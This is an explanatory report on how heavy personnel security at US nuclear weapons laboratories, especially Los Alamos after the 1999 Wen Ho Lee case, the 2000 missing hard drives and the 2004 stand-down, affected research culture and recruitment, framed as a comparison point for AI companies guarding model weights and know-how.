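# What heavy personnel security does to research culture and talent in secret technical programs

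## What is heavy personnel security, and how could it affect research?

Personnel security is the set of measures an organization uses to guard against theft, leaks and sabotage by insiders, the people with authorized access to its secrets. It includes vetting people before they start, limiting what each of them may know, monitoring them at work, and setting rules on their travel and contacts. Governments rely on it in nuclear weapons programs, intelligence agencies and secret military projects. It is "heavy" when a program applies most of these measures at once to its own researchers.

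Secret technical programs need good research as much as they need secrecy. John Hamre, who chaired a US commission on science and security at the national laboratories, argues in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the conflict is within national security, because a country wants both to advance faster than its rivals and to keep them from copying its advances. AI companies now face a version of the same problem. They hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which are stored as files. They also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which exist in code, documents, conversation and people's heads. RAND, a US research institute, has proposed five "insight security levels" for protecting that know-how, ranging from stopping amateurs to resisting the top operations of the most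 capable states.

### What a recruit goes through

The US Energy Department, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, uses nearly every known personnel security measure, so what a recruit goes through there is a good example of heavy personnel security.

*Personnel Security* (2022), the Department of Energy order that governs vetting at the department's sites, allows only US citizens aged 18 or over to hold a security clearance. A clearance is the government's formal decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get limited access if no qualified citizen is available, but not to Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. A foreign physicist therefore cannot do the central work of a weapons laboratory.

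The employer picks the recruit before the investigation starts. The Department of Energy has told job seekers that employers may not require applicants to already hold a clearance. The recruit then fills in a long questionnaire, gives fingerprints and takes a drug test. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates most people, and the FBI investigates those chosen for the most restricted posts. If the investigation finds nothing worrying, the department must grant the clearance. If it does find something, officials can send written questions, hold an interview, ask for a financial statement or arrange a mental health evaluation. A laboratory cannot avoid the wait by having staff cleared in advance for unspecified work, because the department forbids such requests. The wait may be shrinking. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency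 says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official on using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human.

The department's highest clearance, the Q clearance, makes its holder eligible for all levels of Restricted Data but does not by itself grant access. Under the need-to-know rule, cleared people of any rank may see only what their assigned work requires. A senior weapons designer with a Q clearance, for example, has no general right to read a colleague's files.

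Compartmentalization means dividing a program's information into separately controlled parts so that few people see the whole. The Manhattan Project did this while building the first atomic bombs, and the Energy Department does it today with some weapons data. One category covers a weapon's vulnerability to deliberate unauthorized detonation, and another covers the controls on its use. Special access programs are stricter still. They are classified programs with tighter controls than ordinary classification, and people must be on a named access list as well as hold a clearance to get in.

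Some staff also face polygraph screening, in which employees or applicants who are not suspected of anything take lie-detector tests. The machine records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The number of people subject to screening has varied widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department began screening in 1999 with about 800 people, and Congress soon told it to cover 13,000. By the department's figures, a 2006 rule cut the number subject to testing from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500.

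The rule in force in July 2026, the eCFR's *Covered persons subject to a CI evaluation and polygraph*, requires a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years for Department of Energy employees with regular access to Top Secret material or with access to special access programs. The department may add a polygraph if the evaluation reveals a foreign connection or if another agency asks for one. It may also pick people at random, so it can still screen employees it has no specific reason to suspect. Employees who refuse lose access to the protected material under a companion section reproduced on FindLaw. The standing objection is that screening produces false positives, in which innocent people are flagged as suspects. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2003 that polygraph screening at the department would either flag too many loyal employees or miss too many serious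 threats.

At work, the researcher uses monitored computers. According to the Department of Commerce, a November 2012 presidential memorandum requires federal agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks. The Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2024) extends monitoring to unclassified systems "where feasible", and a central office combines the results with information from personnel, security and counterintelligence staff. Security offices also run automated checks on cleared people, using government and commercial databases, for as long as they hold a clearance.

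The reporting duties reach furthest into private life. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), anyone with access to classified information must submit an itinerary for private foreign trips and, with some exceptions, get approval before leaving. Cleared people must also report continuing ties of affection or obligation with foreigners. Q clearance holders must also report marriages, live-in partners, foreign bank accounts, votes in foreign elections, and windfalls of $10,000 or more. Cleared people must even report a colleague's heavy drinking, unexplained wealth, apparent mental illness, or "unwillingness to comply with rules".

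Researchers need permission to publish. The Congressional Research Service lists restrictions on publishing among the Energy Department's long-standing counterintelligence practices, and reviewers check papers and talks for classified content before release. A researcher who leaves attends a final security briefing and signs a termination statement, and the department withdraws the clearance within days. The researcher must still keep the secrets. Anyone who stays away for more than two years normally goes through the clearance process again as a new applicant, which makes it harder to return from a job at a university or company.

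Several bodies impose these measures. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act and has at times ordered particular steps, such as wider polygraph testing. The Director of National Intelligence sets clearance criteria and reporting duties for the whole executive branch. The Energy Department applies those rules, adds its own, and requires the contractors that run its laboratories to follow them under their contracts. A laboratory director who thinks a rule is foolish can therefore do little about it alone. In August 2026 the department replaced eight older orders with the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which gives local federal officials somewhat more room to fit security to each site's risks, but the department's personnel security order stayed in force.

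### How corporate confidentiality differs

Most technology companies protect secrets with nondisclosure agreements, limits on file access, and some monitoring of work accounts. The employer writes these rules and can relax them. An employee who breaks them usually faces dismissal and a lawsuit, though stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime.

Under a clearance system, the state rather than the employer decides who can be trusted with secret work. It investigates a person's life outside work, keeps checking for years, and can end their career at every cleared employer by revoking one clearance. US law stops private companies from copying parts of this system on their own. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most of them from polygraph screening, and immigration law generally forbids them to insist on citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

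Many private employees are nevertheless subject to both regimes. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* puts the number of cleared industry employees at over one million, across 12,000 facilities, and the government's travel-reporting rules also apply to them.

### The weapons laboratories

The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain US nuclear weapons. They are a better comparison for a civilian research organization than an intelligence agency would be, because they employ scientists who could work elsewhere and do classified and unclassified research side by side.

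They are also by far the best-documented case, since Congress, auditors and outside panels have investigated them for decades. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) cites an earlier panel's analysis of about 115 investigations and reports on security at the department and its laboratories between 1979 and 1999. The topics it lists for this literature include physical protection, foreign visitors, information security and counterintelligence, but not research output. The effect on the scientists got high-level attention after a security crackdown that began at Los Alamos in 1999, first from Baker and Hamilton and then from Hamre's commission.

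### Three routes from security to research

Personnel security can change research by affecting who joins and stays, changing how people feel and behave, and restricting the flow of information. These effects can occur separately, and they call for different remedies. For example, higher pay might attract recruits who would otherwise be put off, but it would not help an engineer who is not allowed to see the test data.

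Heavy personnel security affects who joins a program partly by formally excluding people, such as noncitizens, and partly by putting off people who will not wait for a clearance, list their foreign relatives or give up publishing. If this effect were large, there would be long vacancies in fields where many of the qualified people are foreign, candidates would mention the clearance when refusing offers, and the most employable staff would leave soon after the rules tightened. Comparable unclassified laboratories would not show the same pattern. If the effect were small, hiring and turnover would follow pay, location and the job market, and would barely change when the rules did. The National Academy of Sciences accepted that polygraph screening might deter poor security risks from applying, so a fall in applications is not entirely a loss. But the number of applicants does not show how many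 of the people who stayed away were poor security risks and how many were good physicists.

Heavy personnel security can also affect how the people who remain feel and behave. Hamre's commission found that trust had broken down at the Energy Department. Security officers thought that scientists did not appreciate the threats and needed detailed rules, while scientists thought that the officers cared more about showing compliance than about protecting secrets. Baker and Hamilton urged the department to drop its "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that employees could report lapses without fear of undue punishment, which implies that harsh enforcement can make secrets less safe.

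If this kind of effect were large, morale would fall mainly among the people a new measure covers. Stronger evidence would be that those people avoid foreign colleagues even where the rules allow contact, report fewer of their own mistakes, and steer away from work that might attract attention. If the effect were small, people would complain a lot but change little about how they work. Morale surveys alone cannot show how large the effect is, since annoyed scientists may still do excellent work.

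Restricting information can slow research even when every researcher is excellent and content. Baker and Hamilton write that good science needs "freewheeling debate" and the cross-fertilization of ideas, while good information security divides knowledge into small areas. An engineer may spend months on a problem that a group down the corridor has already solved. A mistake may survive because the person who would have spotted it was not allowed to see the work. If these effects were large, we would expect to find duplicated work, sudden progress when managers removed barriers, and serious flaws discovered as soon as new people saw the design. If they were small, the compartments would roughly match how the work divides anyway, informal contact would fill the gaps, and secret projects would make about as many errors as open projects of similar difficulty. Comparable open projects are hard to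 find, particularly for nuclear weapons.

In practice, the effects are hard to separate. If a physicist resigns because compartmentalization made the job dull, the resignation will appear in the personnel statistics as a retention problem.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Much of the relevant record is classified, which hampers even researchers working for the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, a congressionally funded study of new methods for security evaluations concluded that more data on actual security compromises "would be exceptionally useful". The National Academy of Sciences found only one field study of the accuracy of pre-employment polygraph screening, and that study was flawed.

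The benefits of strict vetting are also hard to measure. A spy who gives up on a laboratory because its vetting looks too strict leaves no trace, so a laboratory with no known spies may have deterred them, missed them or never interested them. Some of the harms are hard to measure too, because nobody has a record of the scientists who never applied.

Much of the available testimony comes from commissions, which governments tend to convene after scandals. Baker and Hamilton began work after two hard drives holding nuclear weapons information went missing at Los Alamos. They interviewed dozens of people, sent out a questionnaire and reported within about three and a half months, while a criminal investigation was under way. They described a "devastating effect" on the laboratory's morale and productivity. Their account is useful evidence about a crisis, but poor evidence about how the same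 staff would feel after five quiet years under the same rules.

Security usually tightens alongside other changes, such as new managers, public accusations or a stand-down, an ordered halt to a laboratory's normal work. Hamre judged that the Energy Department's management problems predated the Los Alamos scandals and that the security reforms then made them much worse, so both contributed to the trouble that followed. The most informative cases are the few where one measure changed while most other things stayed the same, or where a measure covered some groups and not others.

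Written rules are an unreliable guide to what staff experience. According to Defense One (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, audited the insider threat program that the Energy Department set up in 2014. The program still lacked seven required measures, even after independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations.

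## What happened when Los Alamos tightened security after 1999?

Los Alamos had two security scandals in 1999 and 2000 and a third in 2004. Officials responded with new restrictions, a criminal inquiry and finally a halt to almost all work. This is the fullest record of a sudden tightening of personnel security at any working research laboratory. The effects of the new rules are hard to isolate, though, because they coincided with a prosecution, a wildfire and a technology boom that was drawing computer scientists into industry. There is fairly good evidence that the crackdown put off foreign and Asian American scientists, but the evidence that it reduced scientific output in 1999 and 2000 is almost entirely testimony.

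### The Wen Ho Lee case

By early 1999 the FBI suspected that Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen at Los Alamos who wrote computer simulations of nuclear explosions, had given China secrets about the American W88 warhead. Lee lost his job that March. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a House committee reported in May that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, and in June a presidential advisory board called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy". In September Congress voted to create the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, to oversee nuclear weapons work.

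The Justice Department indicted Lee in December 1999 on 59 felony counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. It never charged him with espionage, although 39 of the counts alleged an intent to injure the United States and help a foreign nation, according to a House speech in the Congressional Record (2000). Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count and went free. The judge apologized to him in court and said the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation", as ABC News reported in *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*.

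According to Democracy Now!, the attorney general and the FBI director told senators that the government would probably have won at trial and had struck the deal out of concern for national security. Lee had admitted copying weapons data onto portable tapes, and several of the tapes were still missing when he was released. CBS News, in *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*, reported that a later Justice Department review found the FBI's investigation "deeply and fundamentally flawed" but rejected the claim that investigators had singled Lee out for his race. His colleagues could be alarmed without thinking him innocent, because they had watched a fellow scientist go to solitary confinement for something that, by Lee's account, others at the laboratory also did.

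### Restrictions on foreign scientists

Although the 459 foreign nationals employed at the laboratory in 1999 worked only on unclassified research, they came under restrictions within weeks of the scandal. That June, the laboratory's Fellows, a group of 72 senior scientists and engineers, wrote in their *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1999) that managers had shut several foreigners out of their offices, temporarily suspended foreign nationals from working, and declined to renew some postdoctoral researchers' appointments under newly applied criteria.

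The Fellows also gave one of the few pieces of direct evidence on recruiting. In February 1999 the laboratory chose five people, all foreign, for its most sought-after postdoctoral fellowships. Three of them, from Russia, China and India, turned the offer down. These included the top two candidates, who told their sponsors that the situation at the laboratory was the reason. Three refusals is a tiny sample, and the Fellows, who were arguing against the restrictions, did not say how many candidates refuse in an ordinary year. Still, a candidate's stated reason is better evidence than most of what exists on this subject.

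In November 1999 a moratorium on hiring foreign nationals took effect, though the energy secretary could grant waivers. The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* described its effect on Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose research was unclassified. Thompson had to withdraw a job offer to a postdoctoral candidate he had been recruiting for almost a year, and a joint project with Russian scientists went on hold indefinitely. One of his foreign colleagues had already left, no longer comfortable at the laboratory. Another researcher, Feng Gai, told the newspaper that he had moved to the University of Pennsylvania partly because of the Lee affair. The Fellows' account of an unnamed Chinese scientist who turned down a permanent post to go there probably describes the same departure.

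The restrictions also changed behavior they did not cover. The Christian Science Monitor reported that scientists had become less willing even to suggest unclassified projects with foreign partners, and less likely to hire postdoctoral researchers from certain countries because they could not tell how those researchers would fare later.

Daukantas reported in *Energy labs tighten up* that the moratorium had little effect on the hiring of postdoctoral fellows, since only 3 of the 56 people who applied in December 1999 were foreign nationals. That number looks alarmingly low compared with the Fellows' count of 340 applicants between December 1997 and February 1999, of whom 53 percent were foreign. At that rate, about 30 of the 56 would have been foreign.

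The moratorium alone probably does not explain the gap. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the new measures covered only scientists from "sensitive" countries such as China and Russia, which had supplied about two fifths of the foreign applicants. Even if all of those applicants had stayed away, a group of 56 would still have included around 22 foreigners. Total applications fell only from an average of about 68 a quarter to 56, so Americans seem to have taken many of the missing foreigners' places. Foreigners may have stopped applying, or Los Alamos staff may have stopped encouraging them, which would fit the reports of mentors who had decided not to recruit foreigners. One quarter's figures are not enough to establish the cause, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of application.

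The moratorium probably did little for security. Foreign nationals had almost no access to classified material, so a leak through them would normally have required a cleared American to break the rules. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) warned that a response focused on foreigners could misdirect effort and leave the real source of espionage undiscovered. The energy secretary's own advisers concluded that foreign visitors could safely be given managed access, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Advisory Board Releases Report on Energy Department's Foreign Visits* (1999). Many lawmakers still wanted new limits on scientific exchange with China, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Spy Scare Taints Labs' Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say*. Their argument concerned Chinese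 espionage in general and did not depend on showing that foreign postdoctoral researchers at Los Alamos had taken anything.

The department also planned polygraph tests for scientists with access to nuclear secrets, and in late December 1999 The Christian Science Monitor reported that they were expected to begin soon. Weapons scientists objected, and 466 of them signed a web petition organized by an employee group at Lawrence Livermore. That December, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced that fewer tests would be enough, according to Daukantas.

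### The missing hard drives

The second scandal began on May 7, 2000, when members of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which disables nuclear devices, noticed that two hard drives were missing. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held information that could help someone design a nuclear weapon. The rules required staff to report such a loss within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear of it until June 1. On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier in X Division, which designs weapons. They were inside the division's secure perimeter but outside the vault where they belonged. Hamre later wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that investigators had already searched the area twice.

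Some employees told Baker and Hamilton that nobody had broken the reporting rule. They argued that the drives did not count as missing until May 30, when staff confirmed that they were not at another laboratory for an exercise. Managers rejected this argument. Baker and Hamilton thought that anyone who saw a three-week delay as good practice either did not understand the rules or did not respect them.

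The FBI opened a criminal inquiry. Agents moved into X Division's offices and put up crime-scene tape, and prosecutors questioned staff before a grand jury. Some employees took second mortgages to pay their lawyers. When Baker and Hamilton reported in late September, the inquiry was still open and they did not know whether anyone had stolen, hidden or mislaid the drives.

### What Baker and Hamilton found

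On June 13, three days before the drives reappeared, Richardson asked Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, to review the incident. Besides their interviews and questionnaire, Baker and Hamilton visited Los Alamos and Sandia. On August 8 they held two roundtables at Los Alamos with members of X Division and the emergency team, promising not to name anyone. They avoided the people whom investigators had linked to the loss.

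Their most quoted finding, that the affair had devastated morale and productivity, therefore rests heavily on what the people closest to the FBI inquiry said while it was going on. They gave no figures for papers, experiments or missed deadlines. They attributed the damage to the combined effect of the Lee case, the recent fire at Los Alamos and the hunt for the drives, rather than to security rules alone. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (2000) reports that Maureen McCarthy, the NNSA's chief scientist, also cited new information regulations, uncertain budgets and a decade of confusion about the laboratory's mission.

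Baker and Hamilton are more convincing on why people had stopped reporting lapses, because they explain how it happened and staff comments support them. Admitting a mistake becomes dangerous once it can lead to prosecution. One employee recalled that, three or four years earlier, officials had encouraged people to report violations. Reports shot up, and then the officials "started coming after us". Another had been willing to work with the security office a year before but was now too scared to talk to anyone. A third suggested offering an amnesty, with a modest administrative penalty, to anyone who told the truth about the drives.

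If this account is right, the number of reported violations is a bad measure of security, because employees report more when they trust the people they report to, and a drop in reports may only mean that they are frightened. Baker and Hamilton wanted "zero tolerance" to end for this reason, though they did not want to excuse crimes. They also urged the department to consult staff before imposing new rules.

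Baker and Hamilton judged the department's written policies generally rigorous and found no evidence that gaps in them had caused the loss. They complained, however, that the rules were numerous, changed often and varied between units. In one case, employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, and presumably nobody could leave a classified machine unattended.

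Some scientists wanted stricter vetting. One said that background investigations had deteriorated and that a Q clearance was no longer worth what it had been. The same employee wanted to keep people with the lower-level L clearance out of the building so that everyone inside could speak freely. Another comment was that the laboratory had opposed all of the recent relaxations of security. These people seem to have accepted strict control over who came in, but they objected to inconsistent rules and to punishment once they were inside.

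One anonymous employee at the roundtables said that the emphasis on punishment had driven away 50 percent of Los Alamos's computing-science staff in three years. Baker and Hamilton offered no personnel records to support this claim, and the three years would have begun in 1997, well before the Lee case. People were certainly leaving, but the Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* attributed "a real exodus" from the main computer-science group to better offers from private companies. This was the height of the internet boom, and computer scientists had more job options than weapons designers did.

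### Who turned the laboratory down

In September 2000, Los Alamos spokesman Jim Danneskiold told The Christian Science Monitor that the number and quality of applicants had not fallen. But he said more people were turning down jobs, and acceptances of the most prized positions by Asian and Asian American candidates had "virtually dried up".

Los Alamos was being criticized and had some reason to play down its troubles, so its admission about refusals is probably more reliable than its reassurance about quality. Klaus Lackner, an acting associate director, had predicted in December 1999 that the laboratory would fill its posts but perhaps with weaker people. If he was right, a count of vacancies would not show the damage. Nobody published data that would test this, such as a comparison of the later careers of people hired in those years with those of earlier recruits.

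Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) cited New York Times reporting that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying and fewer were accepting offers. The total number of applicants could still have held steady if others replaced them, as seems to have happened among postdoctoral candidates.

Rising pay in industry could explain why more people of every background refused jobs, but the Lee case better explains why acceptances nearly stopped among Asian and Asian American candidates in particular. This is partly because the case led to an organized boycott. Democracy Now! reported that Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education called for a boycott of the national laboratories in March 2000, and the Association for Asian American Studies followed in May. CBS News reported that Richard Mah, a senior manager at Los Alamos, later said the boycott had greatly hurt the laboratory's ability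 to hire Asian Americans. The organizers were protesting Lee's treatment and what they saw as unequal opportunities at the laboratories, not background checks as such. The weapons laboratories eventually offered to change their hiring and promotion practices if the boycott ended.

The three fellowship refusals came before any boycott, so the protest does not fully explain the recruiting loss. Even so, much of the loss seems to have resulted from a security campaign that appeared to target an ethnic group. A program that applied equally strict rules to everyone might have avoided that part of the loss.

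Livermore, which had no Lee case, offers a rough comparison. Douglass Post, who led about 100 weapons scientists there, told Daukantas that five had recently left. He blamed low morale, nearby Silicon Valley employers, slow clearances and recent security stand-downs. David Cooper, who ran Livermore's computing directorate, disagreed about how much security mattered. He said that the complaints he heard were about a perceived lack of trust, and that people who took jobs at Livermore understood the restrictions before they came. Both may have been right, since Cooper was talking about whether staff could do their work and Post about whether they would stay.

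### Congress goes further, and the Hamre Commission responds

Congress did not follow Baker and Hamilton's advice. Within weeks of their report, it passed a defense bill that required polygraph tests for as many as 5,000 more laboratory employees. The energy secretary could grant waivers, but the grounds for them "shall not include the need to maintain the scientific vitality of the laboratory". President Clinton signed the bill but complained, AIP reported, that Congress was telling the secretary not to do his job. Clinton added that the law could not override the secretary's national security duties, which left some doubt about how strictly the restriction would apply.

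Richardson had meanwhile set up the Hamre Commission in October 2000. Its 19 members included a former CIA director and a former defense secretary as well as prominent scientists, so it was unlikely to simply take the laboratories' side. The commission examined all of the Energy Department's laboratories and reported in May 2002. It concluded that the main problem was a loss of trust between scientists and security staff. Hamre wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the department should not clear a scientist it does not trust, and that once it has cleared someone, it should rely on that person's judgment and keep its checks selective and unobtrusive.

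Hamre described the department's secrets as a few small "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science. The post-1999 measures had covered everything, including laboratories with little classified work. The commission wanted strong protection for the secrets and far less for everything else, with each laboratory director answerable for both science and security. AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002) lists more specific advice, including that the department use polygraphs mainly to investigate known problems and only sparingly for screening, and that it redefine "zero tolerance" to leave room for judgment. The department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations.

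Guarding islands works only if someone can identify them, and the case of the hard drives shows why that is difficult. Officials told Baker and Hamilton that each document on the drives had the correct classification. The danger came from collecting them all on a pocket-sized device, so judging documents one at a time would not have revealed it. Los Alamos later moved toward Hamre's approach. Between late 2003 and early 2005, it cut its stock of classified disks and other portable media from over 80,000 items to about 20,000 and put what remained in 20 central libraries run by security specialists. Part of that work took place during the laboratory's third crisis.

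### The 2004 stand-down

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later, a laser accident partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16 the director, retired vice admiral George "Pete" Nanos, ordered a stand-down of almost the entire laboratory.

The disks had never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for two disks that nobody then created, and later falsified the records to hide the mistake. This comes from GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), which is the most careful cost study of any episode in this history. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office.)

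Safety was as much a cause of the stand-down as security. In the 15 months before it, workers had suffered plutonium contamination, exposure to toxic fumes and electric shocks, and a crane had hit an overhead power line. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. The local NNSA manager told GAO that Los Alamos was ten years behind other department sites in safe working practices.

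Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted them according to risk. Nearly all of the 341 low-risk activities, such as office and unclassified computer work, resumed by mid-August 2004. Most of the 18 riskiest, which involved nuclear materials or classified media, restarted between October 2004 and February 2005, and a few tests remained under special oversight until May. Review teams listed more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and over 400 of them had to be fixed before work could restart.

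The laboratory first estimated the cost of the stand-down at $119 million and the NNSA at up to $367 million. They later raised these figures to $121 million and $370 million. The estimates differ because the laboratory and the NNSA counted partly closed units differently. GAO gives the example of a unit with labor costs of $10,000 a day that spends 10 percent of its time on high-risk work. If only that work was still suspended, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day and the NNSA would count the full $10,000. The laboratory also left out many support costs; including them would have raised its figure to about $155 million. GAO concluded that nobody could calculate the true cost, because Los Alamos had not recorded how employees spent their time. The laboratory spent about $2 billion in fiscal year 2004, so the estimates run from about 6 to 19 percent of a year's operating costs.

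The halt hurt weapons programs most. A final design review for refurbishing the Navy's W76 warhead was three months late, and repairs to a major X-ray test facility were delayed by six months. A project to design a plant for dismantling plutonium weapon cores lost $14 million. The Air Force learned of a recall of a part in the sensors Los Alamos was building for GPS satellites, but could not discuss it with the laboratory during the halt. The halt barely affected basic research, which had fewer deadlines, and some scientists used the time to write papers.

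Almost all the programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to their managers, and only one major delivery date in the nuclear weapons program had changed. The programs caught up partly by dropping less important tests and leaving less time to analyze results. That could have let errors through, although the managers told GAO that tests so far had matched predictions.

Most of the $121 million to $370 million cost at Los Alamos probably came from the decision to stop everything at once and review safety along with security. Halts limited to the security problem cost far less at other sites. A week after Nanos's order, the Energy Department told all its sites to stop work involving the most sensitive portable media until they had counted it, and almost all resumed within six weeks. GAO collected cost figures, which it could not verify, of $4.7 million at Livermore, $2.6 million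 at Sandia and $13.2 million for all sites outside Los Alamos. Los Alamos had more problems to fix, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much of its cost was due to security.

Nanos resigned in May 2005. Many scientists celebrated, but others were considering early retirement, according to Rankin, in *Los Alamos scientists face future*.

### Had Los Alamos simply been lax?

Critics of the laboratory, by contrast, held that security had been poor for decades and that scientists used to ignoring rules complained once somebody enforced them. The advisory board that condemned the department in 1999 could cite decades of earlier warnings. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* likewise describes a decade of security, safety and management weaknesses across the weapons complex. Chris Mechels, a retired Los Alamos employee, told Daukantas that from about 1980 to 1995 the laboratory kept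 secret and open files in different partitions of one system. A spokesman denied this, saying the two networks had always been physically separate. The indictment, however, accused Lee of moving secret files from a secure partition to an open one in 1993 and 1994.

In 2005, members of Congress from both parties complained of a "culture of noncompliance" at Los Alamos, and one suggested closing the laboratory, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005). Laboratory officials told GAO that employees knew the rules but had long regarded safety precautions as too cumbersome and not really necessary. In 2006 the government replaced the University of California, which had run the laboratory alone since the 1940s, with a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel.

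This view deserves considerable weight. The drives left their vault, staff waited three weeks to tell senior managers, and Lee copied weapons data onto tapes that investigators could not find. The laboratory needed better security in 1999, but that need does not justify every measure that followed. Barring foreign postdoctoral researchers from unclassified work did nothing about unlogged drives in a shared vault. Baker and Hamilton proposed sign-out procedures, encryption and bar codes for that problem, and none of these requires scientists to take lie-detector tests or avoid Russian colleagues.

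The concealment in 2004 is the hardest evidence for either side to explain. The falsified records for two imaginary disks fit Baker and Hamilton's theory, which predicts such behavior where staff fear prosecution for a clerical error. But laboratory officials said that employees also tried to cover up the laser accident, which had nothing to do with secrets. In June 2005, after the stand-down, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them did not tell management for seven weeks despite being hospitalized. Fear of espionage charges cannot account for that. Either employees feared punishment of every kind, or they had a habit of keeping problems from managers that predated the crackdown and extended beyond security.

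## Do clearance rules shrink the pool of recruits?

The candidates who turned Los Alamos down in 2000 were reacting partly to a scandal. Clearance rules also screen people out in years without one, mostly through the citizenship requirement and the long wait, since formal denials are rare. The weapons laboratories and plants have still filled nearly all their planned posts in recent years, so any harm is more likely to be in who takes the jobs than in how many are filled.

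### Citizenship

People on temporary visas earn a little over a third of US doctorates in science and engineering, according to the National Science Foundation's annual survey of new doctorates. In engineering and in computer science, they earn more than half. Permanent residents, who are also not citizens, add a few percentage points. None of these graduates can get a clearance when they finish their degrees.

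The permanent loss is smaller than those shares suggest, because many foreign graduates stay and become citizens. A green card holder can usually apply for citizenship after five years. For these graduates, the citizenship rule is a very long delay, and by the time it ends they may have a house, a research group and a good salary somewhere else.

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) reports that candidates for the most critical skilled jobs in the weapons complex are scarcer than in other industries because they must be citizens. It does not estimate how many good candidates the citizenship requirement excludes. LawAI, a research institute, studied how the government could bring in AI experts during an emergency and concluded that the requirement would exclude a significant portion of the AI experts working in America.

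Noncitizens have long been able to do unclassified research at the weapons laboratories, but Congress has now restricted that too. Since April 2025, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories and production plants unless officials grant a waiver. Supporters of tighter access pointed to the thousands of Chinese and Russian citizens admitted each year to Energy Department laboratories, but those totals included the department's non-weapons laboratories, most of which do open science.

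No one seems to have published a measure of the ban's effect on hiring or research. Its most likely long-term harm is the loss of a recruiting route. A Chinese physicist who came to Livermore for unclassified postdoctoral work could once have stayed, become a citizen and then applied for a clearance. Such a physicist will now probably start a career elsewhere.

### Willingness to be investigated

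Some eligible citizens do not want the government to examine their finances, relatives and past drug use, though nobody knows how many. Drug use is the most specific worry in the recent literature. LawAI warns that clearance standards may disqualify or discourage useful people, especially from places such as Silicon Valley where drug use is more common. It recommends that agencies consider looking back over fewer years, or waive the standard more often for experts who pose little risk. The warning is plausible, but LawAI's summary gives no count of the candidates lost. The standards could also discourage people who would have been cleared, if they assume that any past use rules them out.

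### The wait

The official waiting time runs from the day an agency starts collecting a recruit's information to the day it records a decision. In the last stage, adjudication, officials read the results of the investigation and decide whether to grant the clearance.

According to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers, an initial Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee took an average of 243 days, or about eight months, in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. Starting the case took 20 days, investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. The Q clearance has similar requirements to Top Secret, so these figures roughly indicate how long a weapons laboratory recruit waits, but waits at the Energy Department have not always matched those at the Pentagon.

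Clearance waits have also varied a lot. ClearanceJobs (2018) reported that the Energy Department's contractors were waiting 385 days for an initial Top Secret clearance in early 2018, even after officials left out the slowest tenth of cases. By the second quarter of fiscal year 2023, the wait was 109 days, according to a later ClearanceJobs report. A laboratory can therefore lose many recruits in one year and few in another under the same rules, depending on the backlog.

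Recent reforms have sped up investigations but shifted the backlog to adjudication. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group that oversees vetting reform, reports in *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* that the investigation stage for the most sensitive jobs fell from 157 to 60 days. In March 2026, a DCSA official told an advisory committee on industrial security that about 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases were in an adjudication backlog (minutes in NISPPAC, 2026).

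The number of pending investigations has also risen again, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Part of the increase came from automated checks on people who already have clearances. When a check produces an alert that nobody can explain, an investigator has to look into it, and these cases tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Closer monitoring of existing staff therefore leaves investigators less time for new recruits.

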